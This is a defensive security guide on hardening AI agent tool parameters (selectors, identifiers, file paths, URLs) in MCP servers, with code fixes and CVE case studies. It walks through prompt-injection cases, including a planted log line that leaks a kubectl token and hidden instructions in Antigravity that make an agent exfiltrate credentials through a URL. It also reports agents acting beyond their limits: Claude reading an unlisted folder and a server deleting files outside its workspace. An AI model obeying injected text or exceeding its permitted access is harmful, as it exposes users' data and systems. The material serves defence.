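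The repair makes some searches harder. One call can no longer find bookings that leave next week or involve more than ten travellers, so the model has to search twice and combine the results. Filters also can't compare two fields. Frameworks adopted richer filters partly for this kind of convenience. Microsoft (2025) replaced Semantic Kernel's older filter objects with lambda expressions, which it promoted as "highly expressive".

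The agency can recover much of this without accepting free text. An operator that takes a list of values would let staff search for several destinations at once. The handler could also accept nested groups of conditions joined by OR, as long as it limits the nesting depth, adds the brackets itself and keeps the office condition outside them. If staff often need to compare two dates, a developer can add a trip-length field that the model can filter like any other number.

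## Selectors and record identifiers

A selector is text that picks items out of a structure, such as the headings on a web page, the prices in a JSON document or the programs running on a cluster of servers. The travel desk's `read_web_page` tool takes one so that the model can read a hotel's opening hours without the rest of the page. The harm a hostile selector can do depends on the selector language and on how the handler passes the text to the software that evaluates it.

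### What each selector language can do

Five selector languages are common in agents' tools:

| Language | Picks items from | What it can do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | Web pages | Match | Expression |
| Label selectors | Cluster resources | Match | Expression |
| XPath | Web pages and XML | Match and call built-in functions | Expression |
| JSONPath | JSON | Match and call five standard functions, but some libraries run parts of it as code | Expression, or program text in those libraries |
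| jq | JSON | Define functions and load files | Program text |

Web designers use CSS selectors to choose which elements a style applies to, and browser tools reuse them. A CSS selector can test an element's name, attributes and position, and an element either matches or doesn't. Label selectors, which are simpler, compare the short tags that Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a cluster, attaches to each resource.

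XPath also has operators and functions. Most of the functions handle text and numbers, but version 2.0 added one that loads another document, so an auditor should find out whether the library allows it. Browsers still use version 1.0, which lacks that function.

JSONPath is a query language for JSON data, modelled on XPath. Its internet standard, *JSONPath* (Gössner, Normington and Bormann, 2024), defines five functions, which measure length, count results, extract a single value and test text against a pattern. None of them can open a file or start a program. The original 2007 proposal, however, left parts of a query to the surrounding programming language, for example to JavaScript's `eval()`. The standard requires libraries to implement the whole syntax themselves, because `eval()` is safe only if its input is perfectly validated first.

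Some JSONPath libraries can run code contained in an expression. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1615* (2026), versions of the JavaScript package `jsonpath` before 1.3.0 evaluate expressions with a module not designed for untrusted data. A hostile expression can run code on the server, or in the user's browser if the application evaluates it there. Another package, `jsonpath-plus`, runs expressions as JavaScript by design. In *Following the JSON Path*, a 2025 conference talk, Copi advises setting its `eval` option to `none` for untrusted input. An auditor therefore needs to know the package, its version and its settings before grading a JSONPath parameter.

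jq is really a small programming language. According to the manual that Ubuntu distributes, jq programs can define their own functions. A 2024 proposal on GitHub to add a sandbox option notes that they can also load other jq files through `import` and `include`. One reviewer asked whether the option should block `env` too, which reads the environment variables where many applications keep their passwords and access keys. Bashkit, a Rust library with its own version of jq, limits `env` to a set of variables that the application supplies. A team that runs ordinary jq can get a similar result by starting it with an empty environment, in a container without sensitive files.

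### Selectors pasted into scripts and commands

Even a selector language that can only match elements becomes dangerous if the handler pastes the selector into a script. Browser-automation libraries often control a page by sending it JavaScript, with the selector between quotation marks. As with concatenated SQL, a quotation mark in the selector can turn the rest of it into code.

GCVE's *GHSA-3432-fmrf-7vmh* (2025) reports a flaw of this kind in chrome-php, a PHP library that controls the Chrome browser. Aikido's *chrome-php/chrome is vulnerable to CSS injection* (2025) says the library did not escape quotation marks in selectors, so an attacker who could set a selector could run JavaScript in the browser. Version 1.14.0 fixes the flaw. Aikido rates it as low risk, which is reasonable where developers write every selector themselves. The risk is higher where a model writes selectors after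 reading strangers' web pages, especially if the browser is logged in to other sites.

The repair is to keep the script fixed and pass the selector as data. In Playwright, a widely used browser-automation library, the two versions look like this:

```python
# Pasted: the selector becomes part of the script
page.evaluate("document.querySelector('" + selector + "').innerText")

# Passed as data: the script never changes
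page.evaluate("s => document.querySelector(s).innerText", selector)
```

In the second version, `querySelector` receives the selector as a string, regardless of its contents. If the string isn't a valid CSS selector, the browser raises an error.

A tool can also build a selector from a parameter that doesn't look like one. Smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, has a function called `search_item_ctrl_f` that finds words on a page. NVD's *CVE-2025-11844 Detail* reports that in version 1.20.0 the function inserted its input directly into an XPath expression, so hostile input could select elements outside the intended search. Version 1.22.0 fixes this. The flaw is less serious than the one in chrome-php because the injected text is XPath, not JavaScript, but it could still mislead an agent about what is on the page.

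Some XPath libraries can bind the words as a variable, much as a database binds a value. With Python's lxml library, the search would be:

```python
tree.xpath("//*[contains(text(), $words)]", words=text)
```

A browser's built-in XPath function doesn't support such variables, so a handler that uses it can fetch the text of each element with a fixed expression and compare it in ordinary code.

A tool that accepts a selector may also accept a more dangerous parameter. The wait command in PinchTab, a browser-control server, accepts a selector, text, a URL or a JavaScript function. OSV's *GHSA-w5pc-m664-r62v* shows that version 0.8.5 inserted the function's text into a script and ran it without checking the setting that controls script evaluation.

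Tools can also mishandle selectors in their output. MCP Appium, which helps AI assistants test mobile apps, has a tool that returns a page listing selectors for an app's elements. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58500* (2026), versions before 1.85.10 put those selectors into the page's HTML without escaping them. Someone who controlled the app could therefore run a script in the tester's MCP client.

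### Kubernetes tool servers

Many Kubernetes tool servers run `kubectl`, the system's command-line program. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025) describes how mcp-server-kubernetes inserted unvalidated parameters into a shell command, so special characters in a parameter could start another command. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) reports the same mistake in a separate, similarly named project, mcp-kubernetes-server. An attacker could exploit it even in read-only mode, because the shell would run any program, not just `kubectl`.

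Before version 3.9.0, mcp-server-kubernetes also accepted resource types and names that began with a dash in its tools for viewing, describing and deleting resources, and `kubectl` parsed these values as options (OSV, *CVE-2026-61459*, 2026). They bypassed the server's check for dangerous options. An attacker could use one option to redirect `kubectl` to their own server, which would then receive the operator's access token.

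None of these flaws is in the label-selector language itself. They come from the command line, and a handler can avoid it by calling the Kubernetes client library:

```python
pods = cluster.list_namespaced_pod("web", label_selector=selector)
```

The library sends the selector to the cluster as one field of a web request, so no shell or option parser reads it. The handler here fixes the namespace (a named section of the cluster) as `web`.

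### Valid selectors that match too much

Passing a selector as data doesn't limit what it matches. In JSONPath, `$..*` is a valid query that returns every value in the document. If a tool's JSON contains a customer's passport number beside the flight times, a model can select both.

Label selectors can match more resources than intended. For example, `env != production` may be meant to select test systems, but it also matches every resource with no `env` label. A tool that deletes whatever the selector matches would therefore delete a production database that somebody forgot to label. An empty selector is worse, because Kubernetes treats it as matching everything.

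Limiting the data a selector can reach is more reliable than rejecting broad selectors, because an attacker can usually write the same match in another way. The handler can remove private fields from the JSON before the selector runs, or use an account that can reach only one namespace. With XPath, it has to turn the permitted part of a page into a separate document, because an expression that starts inside one element can select its parent. JSONPath has no parent operator, but a query can still refer to the root of whatever document it receives.

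For a tool that changes or deletes things, the handler should first list the matches and stop if there are more than the task needs. It should then act on that list instead of running the selector again, since the matches may have changed. A time limit is also useful. Gössner and colleagues warn that some queries can use exponential processor time or crash a badly written library.

### Identifiers pasted into a web address

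A record identifier is the simplest selector because it picks one item by number or name. It can still cause an injection if a handler pastes it into text that another program parses.

Ananto and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review the code of the tools in their study. In an MCP server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, the model flagged seven tools, four of them for putting an item's identifier unescaped into a REST path. A REST interface gives each record its own web address, so a handler might request `/items/` followed by the identifier. If the identifier contains a slash or a question mark, the server may use its own login to send the request to a different record or operation.

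ToFu could not confirm the four reports, because all but one of the server's 123 tools failed at login when it ran them. Sitecore may reject such requests. A team with a test account can check by sending an identifier that contains a slash and looking at the address the handler requests.

Sitecore's identifiers have a fixed format, known as a UUID, so the repair is short:

```python
item = api.get("/items/" + str(UUID(item_id)))    # wrong format: error
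```

Python converts the text to a UUID and back, so the address can contain only hexadecimal digits and hyphens after `/items/`. URL encoding alone is weaker because it encodes slashes but leaves `..` unchanged, which some web clients treat as a move up one level.

### A valid number for someone else's record

A format check doesn't establish whose record an identifier refers to. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly documented case in which a shop's chatbot passed a customer's order number to a lookup function. The function did not check whether the person asking had placed the order, so a stranger who supplied other order numbers received other customers' email addresses and full shipping details, sometimes for several orders at once.

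Every order number had the same three letters followed by six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the chatbot did not limit the number of requests. Neither a format check nor a parameterised query would have stopped someone from trying them all. Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. Fixing it requires an authorisation check, which decides whether the user may perform the requested action on that particular record.

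Long random identifiers make guessing impractical, but they don't replace authorisation, because the model may copy one from an email or a search result. The problem also occurs outside databases. In tests by Ananto and colleagues, tmux-mcp, a server that manages terminal sessions, shut down sessions that did not belong to it.

### The confused deputy

The shop's lookup function could read every order because it had to serve every customer. It used that access on behalf of the stranger, who didn't have it. This made the function a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights for someone who lacks them.

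CamoFox MCP, a browser-control server, did the same with a password-like key. GitLab's *GHSA-7hgr-7h44-33w2* (2026) reports that the server accepted web requests from anyone who could reach it, then added its own key before passing them to the browser software behind it. Because every request arrived with a valid key, the browser software could not distinguish a stranger's request from a legitimate one.

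The usual remedy is to check the rights of the person who made the request, which requires reliable evidence of who that person is. According to PortSwigger, a common flaw in MCP servers is trusting a session identifier as proof of identity. An identity that the model supplies as an argument is even weaker evidence, because the model may have copied it from an email.

Checking the user's rights isn't always enough, as a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes shows. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes a developer who may deploy programs to a cluster but isn't an administrator. The developer's program writes a specially prepared line to its log. When an operator with much wider rights later asks an agent to read the log, that line can lead the agent to call a general `kubectl` tool with options that leak the operator's access token. A check of the operator's rights would not have blocked the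 call, because the operator is allowed to run that command.

The travel desk has the same problem because its employees may edit every booking. Checking the employee's rights would not stop one customer's email from making the agent send a note to another customer's booking. The handler has to check that the booking belongs to the customer the employee is currently helping.

### Repairing the two tools

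For `read_web_page`, the agency replaces the selector with a choice of named page regions:

```python
REGIONS = {
    "main_text": "main, article",
    "headings": "h1, h2, h3",
    "tables": "table",
    "contact_details": "address",
    "whole_page": "body",
}

@tool
def read_web_page(url, region):
    selector = REGIONS[region]    # any other name raises an error
    page = fetch(url)
    return [element.text for element in page.select(selector)]
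```

The new `region` parameter is a fixed choice, so its total falls from 4 to 1. Some sites don't mark their main text or contact details in the standard way, and the model has to read the whole page on those sites, which costs more and exposes it to more text written by strangers. The agency can add regions for the hotel and airline sites its staff use most.

The server supplies the customer for `update_booking`. When an employee uses the agent, this is the customer whose record the employee has open. If the agency later offers the agent to customers directly, it will be the customer who has signed in.

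```python
@tool
def update_booking(customer_id, booking_id, note):
    changed = db.execute(
        "UPDATE bookings SET note = $1 WHERE id = $2 AND customer_id = $3",
        note, booking_id, session.customer_id)
    if changed == 0:
        raise LookupError("No such booking for this customer")
```

The database checks the owner and saves the note in one statement, so the booking's owner can't change between the check and the save. The error is the same whether the booking doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else, so a caller can't use it to find out which booking numbers are in use. The handler no longer uses the model's `customer_id`, so the agency can remove it from the schema.

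A hostile `booking_id` can now only put the note on another of the same customer's trips. An employee can easily correct that, so the parameter's effect score falls to 0 and its total from 5 to 3. The protection depends on the employee opening the customer's record by hand. If the agency added a tool that let the model open records, an email could cause the model to open another customer's record first, and the check would then approve the wrong booking.

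The repair also rules out some legitimate work. When an airline cancels a flight, an employee may want to add the same note to forty customers' bookings, and the agent can no longer do that in one conversation. The agency could give staff an ordinary form for this, where the employee selects the flight and the server finds the bookings.

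## File paths

The travel desk's two `path` parameters identify files much as `booking_id` identifies a booking, but files are harder to protect because many different paths can lead to the same file. In path traversal, an attacker supplies a path to a file the developer never meant to expose. The text of a path is often misleading, so an auditor has to find out which file it leads to.

### How a path leads to a file

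A path is a list of folders that usually ends with a file. To open `/srv/exports/may.csv`, the operating system starts at the top of the file system, goes into `srv` and then `exports`, and opens `may.csv`. Several features can change the route:

| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Relative parts | `..` means the parent folder, so `/srv/exports/june/../may.csv` leads to `/srv/exports/may.csv` |
| Absolute paths | A path that begins with `/` starts at the top of the file system, not in the program's current folder |
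| Encodings | `%2F` stands for a slash, but only acts as one after some software decodes it |
| Symbolic links | A link redirects the operating system to another path, which may be anywhere on the disk |
| Windows forms | Backslashes also separate folders, paths can begin with a drive letter, and names such as `NUL` and `COM1` refer to devices |

Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article for the programming language Go, that Unix systems and Windows treat `a/../b` differently. Unix follows `a` first, so if `a` is a link to another folder, `..` means that folder's parent. Windows simplifies the path to `b`, even if `a` doesn't exist. A handler that removes `..` by editing the path as text may therefore check a different file from the one Unix opens.

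### Five steps to confine a path

A handler that accepts a path should confirm that it leads to a file inside one permitted folder, the root. The order of the steps matters:

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Decode the value once | The check accepts an encoded slash, and later code decodes it |
| 2. Join the value to the root | A relative path starts from whatever folder the program is running in |
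| 3. Resolve relative parts and links | A path that appears to be inside the root leads outside it |
| 4. Compare whole folder names | A neighbouring folder with a similar name passes the check |
| 5. Open the file without allowing a swap | An attacker puts a link in the path after the check |

Tool arguments normally arrive as JSON, which the orchestrator or server has already parsed. The handler needs to decode percent encoding only if the path came from a URL.

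Python can perform the next three steps in a few lines:

```python
ROOT = Path("/srv/exports").resolve()

def confine(name):
    target = (ROOT / name).resolve()       # steps 2 and 3
    if not target.is_relative_to(ROOT):    # step 4
        raise PermissionError("Outside the export folder")
    return target
```

If `name` is an absolute path, Python discards the root and keeps only `name`, so the comparison in step 4 has to reject it.

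GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026) describes a flaw in version 0.5.8 of the `@sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp` server, which checked the path before resolving links. The function that read the file then followed any link automatically, so a link inside the permitted folder could expose a file outside it.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because paths look like ordinary text. Suppose the root is `/srv/exports` and the resolved path is `/srv/exports-old/clients.csv`. A test that compares only the opening characters accepts this path, because its first 12 characters match the root. Comparing whole names gives the right answer:

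```text
Root:    srv / exports
Target:  srv / exports-old / clients.csv
```

The second names differ, so the file is outside the root. The path check in ToFu, by Ananto and colleagues, avoids the same mistake by resolving both the root and the file that a tool opened, then finding the relative path between them.

### Two mistakes in a filesystem server

Anthropic's reference filesystem server lets an agent list, read and write files in folders that the user specifies at startup. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in the server's path check.

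The first vulnerability, CVE-2025-53110, arose because the access check compared only the opening characters of a path. An agent could list, read and write files in any folder whose path began with the path of a permitted one.

The second, CVE-2025-53109, let a symbolic link lead anywhere on the disk. The server did resolve links and check the result, but its error handling cancelled the check. In simplified form:

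```python
try:
    real = resolve(path)            # fails if the file does not exist
    if not allowed(real):
        raise AccessDenied
    return real
except Exception:                   # also catches AccessDenied
    if allowed(resolve(parent(path))):
        return path
    raise
```

The second half is for new files, which have no real path to resolve yet, so the server checks the parent folder instead. But if `path` is a link to a forbidden file, the first half raises `AccessDenied`, and the second half handles that error as though the file were missing. It checks the folder containing the link, finds that the folder is permitted, and returns the link. When the server opens the link, the operating system follows it to the forbidden file.

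A reviewer could easily approve this code after noticing that it resolves links. A single test with a link leading outside the folder would have exposed the flaw. The fix is to use the parent-folder check only when the error means that the file doesn't exist.

In Beber's demonstration, a user with few privileges created the link with an ordinary system command, and the server read a protected system file through it. Someone who can only send email would need another way to create a link, such as an archive that a tool unpacks. During testing, Claude accessed a folder missing from the server's list, and only afterwards noticed this and commented that it might be a security vulnerability.

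Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on May 1 and released the fixes in version 2025.7.1 on July 1. The OSV advisories for the two flaws, *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), both give a high severity score of 7.3.

### Files that change after the check

Even after `confine` has correctly checked and returned a path, an attacker might replace one of the folders in that path with a link to somewhere else before the handler opens the file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Neil describes another form, in which the attacker moves a folder while the operating system is still following the path, so that `..` leads to an unexpected place.

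These races matter only if an attacker can change the file system while the handler is running. Neil thinks validating the path's text may be enough if the attacker can't do this. An agent's other tools may give the attacker that access, for example by unpacking an archive that contains links or by running code in a sandbox that shares a folder with the host. Tests that send one hostile value at a time are poorly suited to finding races, as Ananto and colleagues acknowledge, so the auditor has to look for them in the code.

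The best protection is to have the operating system enforce the limit while it opens the file. Linux has supported this since version 5.6 through a system call named `openat2`. The program opens the root folder first, then gives Linux that open folder, a path and some flags. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* describes these flags:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Rejects a path that leaves the root at any point, including all absolute paths and absolute links |
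| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the root as the top of the file system, so absolute paths start there |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Rejects every symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Rejects special system links, some of which can lead out of a container |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Rejects a path that crosses into another mounted file system |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` suits most tools because it turns an attempted escape into an error. If something moves during the operation and Linux cannot rule out an escape, the call fails and the program can try again. The manual recommends adding `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly, because the first two flags currently include that protection but may not in future.

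An auditor should check the exact name of the call, because the older `openat` also takes an open folder but, according to a Go design proposal, permits absolute paths and links that lead outside that folder.

Go added a similar feature, `os.Root`, in version 1.24. It also works on Windows, where it rejects reserved device names. In the simplest case, a developer replaces one line:

```go
// Can open a file outside the folder
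file, err := os.Open(filepath.Join(folder, name))

// Returns an error if the name leads outside
file, err := os.OpenInRoot(folder, name)
```

Go (2024) lists the limits of `os.Root` in its source code. `os.Root` does not stop a path from crossing into another mounted file system or reaching device files. It also can't prevent races when a Go program runs on Node.js, the usual environment for JavaScript servers, because Node.js lacks the system functions it needs. Anthropic's filesystem server runs on Node.js, so its developers can't simply copy Go's approach. A team with such a server can run it in a container that holds only the permitted folder and the server's own software, so that a misleading link can reach little else.

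`os.Root` has also had flaws. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes one from July that let a path ending in a slash follow a link out of the root on Unix systems. Versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fix it. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes a race condition from April in the function that changes a file's permissions. Both flaws are good reasons to keep Go up to date, but `os.Root` is still much safer than a check that each developer writes themselves.

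A confined open protects only the program that uses it. The travel desk's `save_export` handler passes a path to a separate converter, which opens the file itself. Even if the handler opened the file safely, the file at that path could still be swapped before the converter opened it.

### Reading, writing and deleting

The auditor should test reading, writing and deleting separately, because they do different kinds of harm and a handler may check only some of them.

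When an attacker gets an agent to read a file, the file's contents enter the model's conversation. The attacker still needs a way to get them out, such as a web request or a message that the agent sends. Reading is therefore less serious in itself, but many agents have a tool that could send the contents out.

Writing is more dangerous because many programs take instructions from files in known locations. On a Mac, for example, a settings file in the LaunchAgents folder can name a program to run when the user signs in. Beber used the link flaw to write such a file, and the calculator opened at the next sign-in. Attackers can use scheduled-task files in a similar way, or the Windows Startup folder, as in the Semantic Kernel flaw CVE-2026-25592.

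An attacker can run code through a file-writing tool that never creates executable files, so a team can't rely on that limit for safety. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, gives an example involving Git, the system that programmers use to track versions of their code. The researchers first considered planting a hook, a script that Git runs at certain moments, but this failed because a hook needs permission to execute, which the agent's file-writing tools did not set. Git's configuration file needs no such permission, yet it can name commands for Git to run when it processes files.

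Deleting files can destroy records or lock administrators out of a server. An agent can do this without a delete tool, since overwriting a file has much the same result. Cyata also found that ordinary Git operations could remove a file from its folder, although a copy stayed in Git's own records. While Ananto and colleagues were testing servers, one called UltimateCoderMCP accidentally deleted files outside its workspace on their machine.

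File permissions can separate the three operations even if a path check fails. The travel desk's service account needs to read files in the attachments folder but not write to it, and it needs to create files in the exports folder. It has no reason to write to start-up folders or its own configuration.

A path check also can't help if the handler uses the path for something besides opening a file. In bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, Sun and colleagues found a file-writing tool that pasted its `path` parameter into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could use the parameter to run commands even if the path didn't point to a real file.

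### The repository path in Anthropic's Git server

In Anthropic's reference Git server, a configured limit had no effect (CVE-2025-68145). A user could start the server with a `--repository` option naming the one repository, or project folder, that the agent was supposed to use. The model also set a `repo_path` parameter on every tool call, and Cyata found that the server never compared the two. The agent could therefore use any repository that the server's account could reach.

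The `git_init` tool, which creates a repository, had an even wider reach because it accepted any folder, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-68143. Together, the two flaws let an attacker turn a folder of private keys into a repository and use the other Git tools to read its contents. If the agent could also write files, the attacker could change the new repository's configuration and run code.

Cyata reported the path problems on June 24, 2025, and Anthropic closed the report as informative the next day. On July 6 Cyata sent a second report, which demonstrated code execution and added a flaw in a command argument, CVE-2025-68144. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. The public records were published on December 17. The first report should have been enough, since it showed that a documented restriction had no effect.

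Anthropic fixed one of the two path flaws by removing `git_init`, because the server is meant to work only with existing repositories, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) describes the fix for the other flaw, a check that resolves both paths, following any symbolic links, and confirms that the requested path is inside the configured one.

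A third path flaw became public in February 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), `git_add`, which selects files for the next saved version, accepted relative paths that led outside the repository. An agent could then save a private file in the project's history and send it to a remote server. The earlier fix covered the `repo_path` parameter, but this flaw was in `files`.

| Flaw | Parameter | First fixed version |
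|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `repo_path` in `git_init` | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | `repo_path` in the other tools | 2025.12.17 or 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2026-27735 | `files` in `git_add` | 2026.1.14 |

For the second version number, MITRE lists 2025.12.17, while GitLab and Cyata list 2025.12.18. An auditor can avoid this discrepancy by requiring 2026.1.14 or later, which fixes all three.

### How common path flaws are

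Kennedy (2026), in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, reports that Endor Labs, a software-security company, examined 2,614 MCP implementations and found that 82% "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal". This does not mean that 82% are vulnerable, because a server can use such an operation safely, for instance by checking the path first or by opening only a file that the developer named.

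Ananto and colleagues counted confirmed flaws instead, so the two results answer different questions:

| | Endor Labs | Ananto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Implementations that use risky file operations | Path flaws that the researchers reproduced |
| Result | 82% | 64 flaws |
| Out of | 2,614 implementations | 273 servers with 3,405 tools |

The 64 flaws affect at most 64 of the 273 servers, or 23%, since one server can have several flaws. The true rate could be higher, because many of the 3,405 tools never ran successfully in the tests, often for lack of a login or an outside service. The servers also aren't a random sample, since the researchers chose projects with at least ten GitHub stars and could test only those that ran on their machine.

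Endor Labs' figure is useful for planning an audit because it suggests that most MCP servers contain file operations worth tracing, though it doesn't predict what the trace will find.

### Taking paths away from the model

The travel desk can avoid most of these problems because neither tool really needs a path from the model. For `read_attachment`, the agency gives each attachment a number when it arrives:

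```python
@tool
def read_attachment(attachment_id):
    row = db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT stored_name FROM attachments "
        "WHERE id = $1 AND customer_id = $2",
        attachment_id, session.customer_id)
    if row is None:
        raise LookupError("No such attachment for this customer")
    with open(os.path.join(ATTACHMENT_FOLDER, row.stored_name), "rb") as file:
        return file.read()
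```

As in `update_booking`, the query also checks the owner. The server has to generate `stored_name` itself when it saves the attachment. If it kept the customer's file name, a hostile path from the email could enter the database and later reach `open`.

The application lists the customer's attachments with their original names so that the model can select the right number. Those names come from a stranger and could contain a prompt injection, but they no longer determine which file the handler opens. The new parameter is still a locator, but its effect score falls to 0 because a hostile value can only open another of the same customer's attachments, and its total falls from 4 to 3.

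For `save_export`, the server chooses the whole path:

```python
@tool
def save_export(format):
    export_id = str(uuid4())                 # a new random name
    target = os.path.join(EXPORT_FOLDER, export_id)
    subprocess.run([CONVERTER, BOOKINGS_FILE, target, format], check=True)
    db.execute("INSERT INTO exports (id, employee_id) VALUES ($1, $2)",
               export_id, session.employee_id)
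    return export_id
```

This removes `path` from the inventory. Each export gets a new name, so it can't overwrite an earlier one. If only the service account can write to the folder, an outsider can't plant a link there before the converter opens the file. The `format` parameter still reaches the converter's option parser and needs a separate fix.

Employees can no longer choose a file's name and folder. The agency can restore most of that convenience with a download page that lists each employee's exports and lets them name the copy they save. If staff want the agent to suggest a title, the tool can accept one and store it in the database as a label, separate from the path.

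Some agents can't easily avoid using file paths. A coding assistant has to open files that nobody numbered in advance and create new ones in folders the user chooses. Its file tools need all five steps of the confinement check, preferably with the operating system enforcing the last one.

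## URLs and command-line arguments

Like a file path, a URL identifies a resource to open, but the resource can be on any machine the tool's server can reach. That machine also receives the URL, so a request can send data out as well as fetch a page. At the travel desk, the model sets the whole `url` in `read_web_page`. It also sets `format` in `save_export`, and the handler passes that value to a separate converter as a command-line argument.

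### The parts of a URL

Suppose a customer sends the travel desk this link to a hotel's page:

`https://www.hotel-azul.example:443/rooms/twin?guests=2`

| Part | In this link | What someone who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Change how the tool opens the URL. With `file`, some libraries read a file from the server's own disk |
| Host | `www.hotel-azul.example` | Send the request to an internal system or to their own site |
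| Port | `443` | Reach a different program on the same machine, such as an administration panel |
| Path | `/rooms/twin` | Pick another page or operation, or write data into the address |
| Query string | `guests=2` | Change the request's options, or write data into the address |

Some handlers fix the host and let the model set only the path. This works only if the web library doesn't let the path override the host. Forkast describes an MCP server whose developers expected one parameter to contain a path. The server passed it to Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, which also accepts a complete URL there. A caller could therefore replace the host, much as an absolute file path replaces the root folder when Python joins the two.

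### Requests to internal addresses

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. A company's firewall may block requests from the internet to its internal systems, but a tool server often runs behind that firewall, where many systems accept requests without a login. When the tool fetches an internal address, it returns the response to the model, and the attacker may be able to extract it from there.

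Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to a simple text format, accepted any address. Its documentation, reproduced in Socket's *markitdown-mcp*, lists one tool with one parameter, `uri`, which accepts `http`, `https`, `file` and `data` addresses. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that the security company BlueRock found a way to use the tool to reach the internal metadata service on a machine rented from Amazon. This service gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the cloud account. An attacker with those credentials could do whatever the machine's role allowed, which in some accounts is nearly everything. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* adds that the `file` scheme let a caller read the server's own files.

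Microsoft replied that customers faced little risk because a user would have to misuse the feature on purpose. According to OX Security's *New MCP Security Flaws*, Microsoft also rejected a related report on the same server, saying the software was working as intended. The server does what its documentation promises, but if an agent reads strangers' documents, a document's author can choose the address when the user has asked only for a summary.

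The recommended precaution, according to Bishop Fox, is to accept connections only from the same machine, because the server has no authentication. This keeps strangers from calling the tool directly, but it can't stop the team's own agent from passing on a hostile address. Amazon's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, helps more because a program must first get a token through a different kind of web request, which a tool that only fetches pages can't send. Petri reports that most Amazon machines still relied on the older version.

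BlueRock also scanned about 7,000 MCP servers and, according to Forkast, found 36.7% of them vulnerable to SSRF. An unrestricted fetch does serious harm only if the server can reach something valuable to an attacker, so the figure is better evidence of how often developers fail to restrict URLs than of how many deployments are exploitable.

An attacker can also supply an address outside the tool's parameters. In versions of mcp-atlassian before 0.17.0, the server took the address of the company's Atlassian system from a header of the incoming web request without checking it. Anyone on the same network could redirect the server's requests, and researchers combined this with a path traversal flaw to run code on a developer's computer. An auditor should therefore search for every outgoing request in the server's code, including those that no tool parameter affects.

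### Private data written into a URL

Unlike SSRF, which does its harm mainly through the response, URL leakage does its harm through the request itself, so a handler that discards the response still leaks the data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full URL of each request and commonly logs it. If a prompt injection makes a model request a URL on the attacker's site with a customer's email address in the query string, the attacker can read the email address in the site's log.

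PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* documents a November 2025 case involving Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in AI agents. The researchers gave an agent an online guide in which they had hidden instructions in tiny print. The agent followed the instructions and collected cloud credentials and pieces of code, encoded them as query parameters and had a browser agent open the resulting URL. The URL pointed to webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests it receives. Antigravity's browser had an allowlist, but it included webhook.site by default.

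The researchers demonstrated this on their own data and give no success rate. A more resistant model would probably follow such instructions less often, but the allowlist would still have let the request through.

### Five checks, in order

Bishop Fox recommends most of the checks below. Each deals with something that the ones before it can miss:

| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
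| 1. Permit only certain schemes, usually just `https` | The tool reads local files |
| 2. Permit only certain hosts and ports | The tool contacts any site or internal system that an attacker names |
| 3. Look up the host's address and reject internal ones | A public name leads to an internal machine |
| 4. Repeat the first three checks for every redirect | A permitted page forwards the tool to a forbidden one |
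| 5. Limit outgoing traffic at the network | A mistake in the handler exposes everything the server can reach |

In Python, the handler's part looks roughly like this:

```python
def check(url):
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    if parts.scheme != "https":                          # check 1
        raise PermissionError("Scheme not permitted")
    if parts.hostname not in HOSTS or parts.port not in (None, 443):
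        raise PermissionError("Host or port not permitted")   # check 2
    address = look_up_ipv4(parts.hostname)
    if not ip_address(address).is_global:                # check 3
        raise PermissionError("Internal address")
    return parts, address

def fetch(url):
    for _ in range(5):
        parts, address = check(url)
        response = send(parts, address)    # does not follow redirects
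        if not response.is_redirect:
            return response
        url = urljoin(url, response.headers["Location"])      # check 4
    raise ConnectionError("Too many redirects")
```

The second check compares the whole host name, because searching the entire URL for a permitted name would also match one in the path or query string, where it has no effect on the destination.

Code must enforce any limit on which URLs a tool can fetch. Microsoft's server for its Learn documentation had a fetching tool, and the description given to the model required URLs to be on microsoft.com. Tenable found that the server never checked this and would also fetch Google's home page. Anyone could call the tool without logging in. Microsoft has since patched it.

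The third check matters most for tools that must read the open web and so can't be restricted to a short list of hosts. A domain's owner decides which address it leads to and can choose an internal one. The owner can also change the address between the check and the request, which is called DNS rebinding. `send` therefore connects to the address that `check` approved and doesn't look up the name again, though it must still verify the site's certificate against the host name.

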